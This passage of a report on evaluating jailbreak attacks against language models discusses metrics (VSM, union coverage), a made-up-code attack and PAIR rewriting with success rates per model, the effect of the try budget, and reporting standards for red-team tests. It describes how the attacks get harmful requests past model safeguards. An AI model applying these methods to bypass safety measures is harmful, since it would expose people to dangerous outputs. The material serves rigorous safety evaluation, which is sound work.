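Maple and colleagues calculated both measures for two attacks on small open models, using 100 harmful requests. One attack teaches the model a made-up code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They varied the code and the number of examples, which gave 36 settings. In the other attack, called PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request in response to the target model's answers. They tested nine settings of PAIR, combining three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting.

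| Attack | Target model | Best | Mean | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up code | Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Made-up code | Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Made-up code | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |

For the made-up code on Mistral, the VSM is (81 − 15.9) / 81 = 0.80. The best setting succeeded about five times as often as the average one, but it failed on 19 requests where at least one other setting succeeded. A developer who defended against only the best setting would leave many of these weaknesses in place.

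The VSM depends heavily on which settings the researchers include, so they could raise it by adding settings that hardly ever work. Six of the 36 settings on Mistral used the most effective version of the code and averaged 66 percent, while the other 30 averaged 6 percent. For those six alone, the VSM would be 0.19 instead of 0.80. The PAIR figures on Mistral have a similar problem, because the mean covers all nine settings but the 88 percent union covers the three templates with three rounds each. For those three settings, the VSM is 0.14.

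VSM also needs enough requests per setting. Suppose all 300 random stacks in the 20,000-query plan had a true success rate of 10 percent. With eight requests each, the best stack would probably succeed on four by luck, giving a VSM of (50 − 10) / 50 = 0.8 even though no stack is better than another. For the random part, a table comparing how many stacks had zero, one, two or more successes with the counts expected if all stacks were equally effective would be more informative.

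### A union needs a stated budget

A union can only grow as researchers add settings, because each setting gives every request another chance to succeed. With 36 independent tries at the mean rate of 15.9 percent, a request would succeed at least once 99.8 percent of the time, so repeated tries alone would produce about the 100 percent coverage seen on Mistral. The same calculation gives 93 percent for Qwen3 and 63 percent for Llama. Their measured coverage was lower, at 85 and 43 percent, probably because some requests fail under nearly every setting.

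So high coverage doesn't show that different settings expose different weaknesses. To test that, researchers would have to compare the 36 settings with 36 tries of the best setting on the same requests. Maple and colleagues didn't report this comparison. Their result still matters for an attacker who can make 36 tries, but a report should give UC with the number of tries. In the 20,000-query plan, the 12 single transformations run on the same 100 requests, so the evaluator could report their union after 12 tries. Giving each plain request 12 tries for comparison would take another 1,100 queries.

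The budget can change which attack looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a fictional-scenario attack with one that repeatedly rewrites the request. The fictional scenario had a success rate of 32 percent with one answer per request, while rewriting had a rate of 64 percent with up to 25. When both attacks had at most five answers per request, the fictional scenario's rate was 66 percent and rewriting's was 16 percent. The rewriting attack also went from five parallel searches to one in the second comparison, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

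Plotting the success rate against the number of tries avoids having to choose a single budget. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this curve from a smaller test. It assumes that success probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is estimated from the data. With α = 0.4, ten times as many tries would cut that share by about 60 percent. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted success rates after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method that treated each request's measured rate as exact was off by 12 points.

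### What a report must state

Official guidance doesn't yet settle how to report such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a draft until March 2026, and a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves red-team testing out of its scope. For others to interpret the results, a report on stacked transformations should state:

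- The exact model version, test dates, reasoning level and sampling settings, and whether the provider's filters were active.
- The classes of transformation, the number of versions of each, the allowed lengths and orders, the validity rules and the resulting number of stacks. If the test will inform a release decision, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* adds that the report must explain why each attack and hazard is in or out.
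- How each part chose its stacks, including the probabilities behind random draws, the strength of any array and what a guided search or expert knew beforehand.
- The number and source of the requests, which ones the evaluator held back for confirmation, and the success rate of the plain requests with the same number of tries.
- The number of tries per request, when the evaluator stopped, and how several tries became one result. *Best-of-N* evaluations count a request if any try succeeds, while *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if all do. For a request that succeeds half the time, ten tries would give 99.9 percent under one rule and 0.1 percent under the other.
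- The definition of success, the judge's version and thresholds, its error rates for each model and kind of stack, and whether the same judge guided the search. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translation attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted, but 2.7 percent of the time when a language model judged the content. On one target, 31 of 50 answers had merely translated the request back into English.
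- Successes and attempts for each part separately, with margins of error that include the judge's mistakes, and an upper limit wherever the evaluator found nothing. MLCommons withheld each system's results by hazard because it could not yet calculate such margins.
- For any claim of synergy or interference, the no-interaction rule and the success rates in all four cells.
- The number of queries to the target and to any helper models, the tokens used, the prices on the test date and the hours of expert work.
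- What the evaluator withheld, and who can inspect it. The report can give the full distribution of success rates under numbered labels without revealing which stacks worked. MLCommons keeps its prompts, templates and code private but lets authorised auditors examine them.
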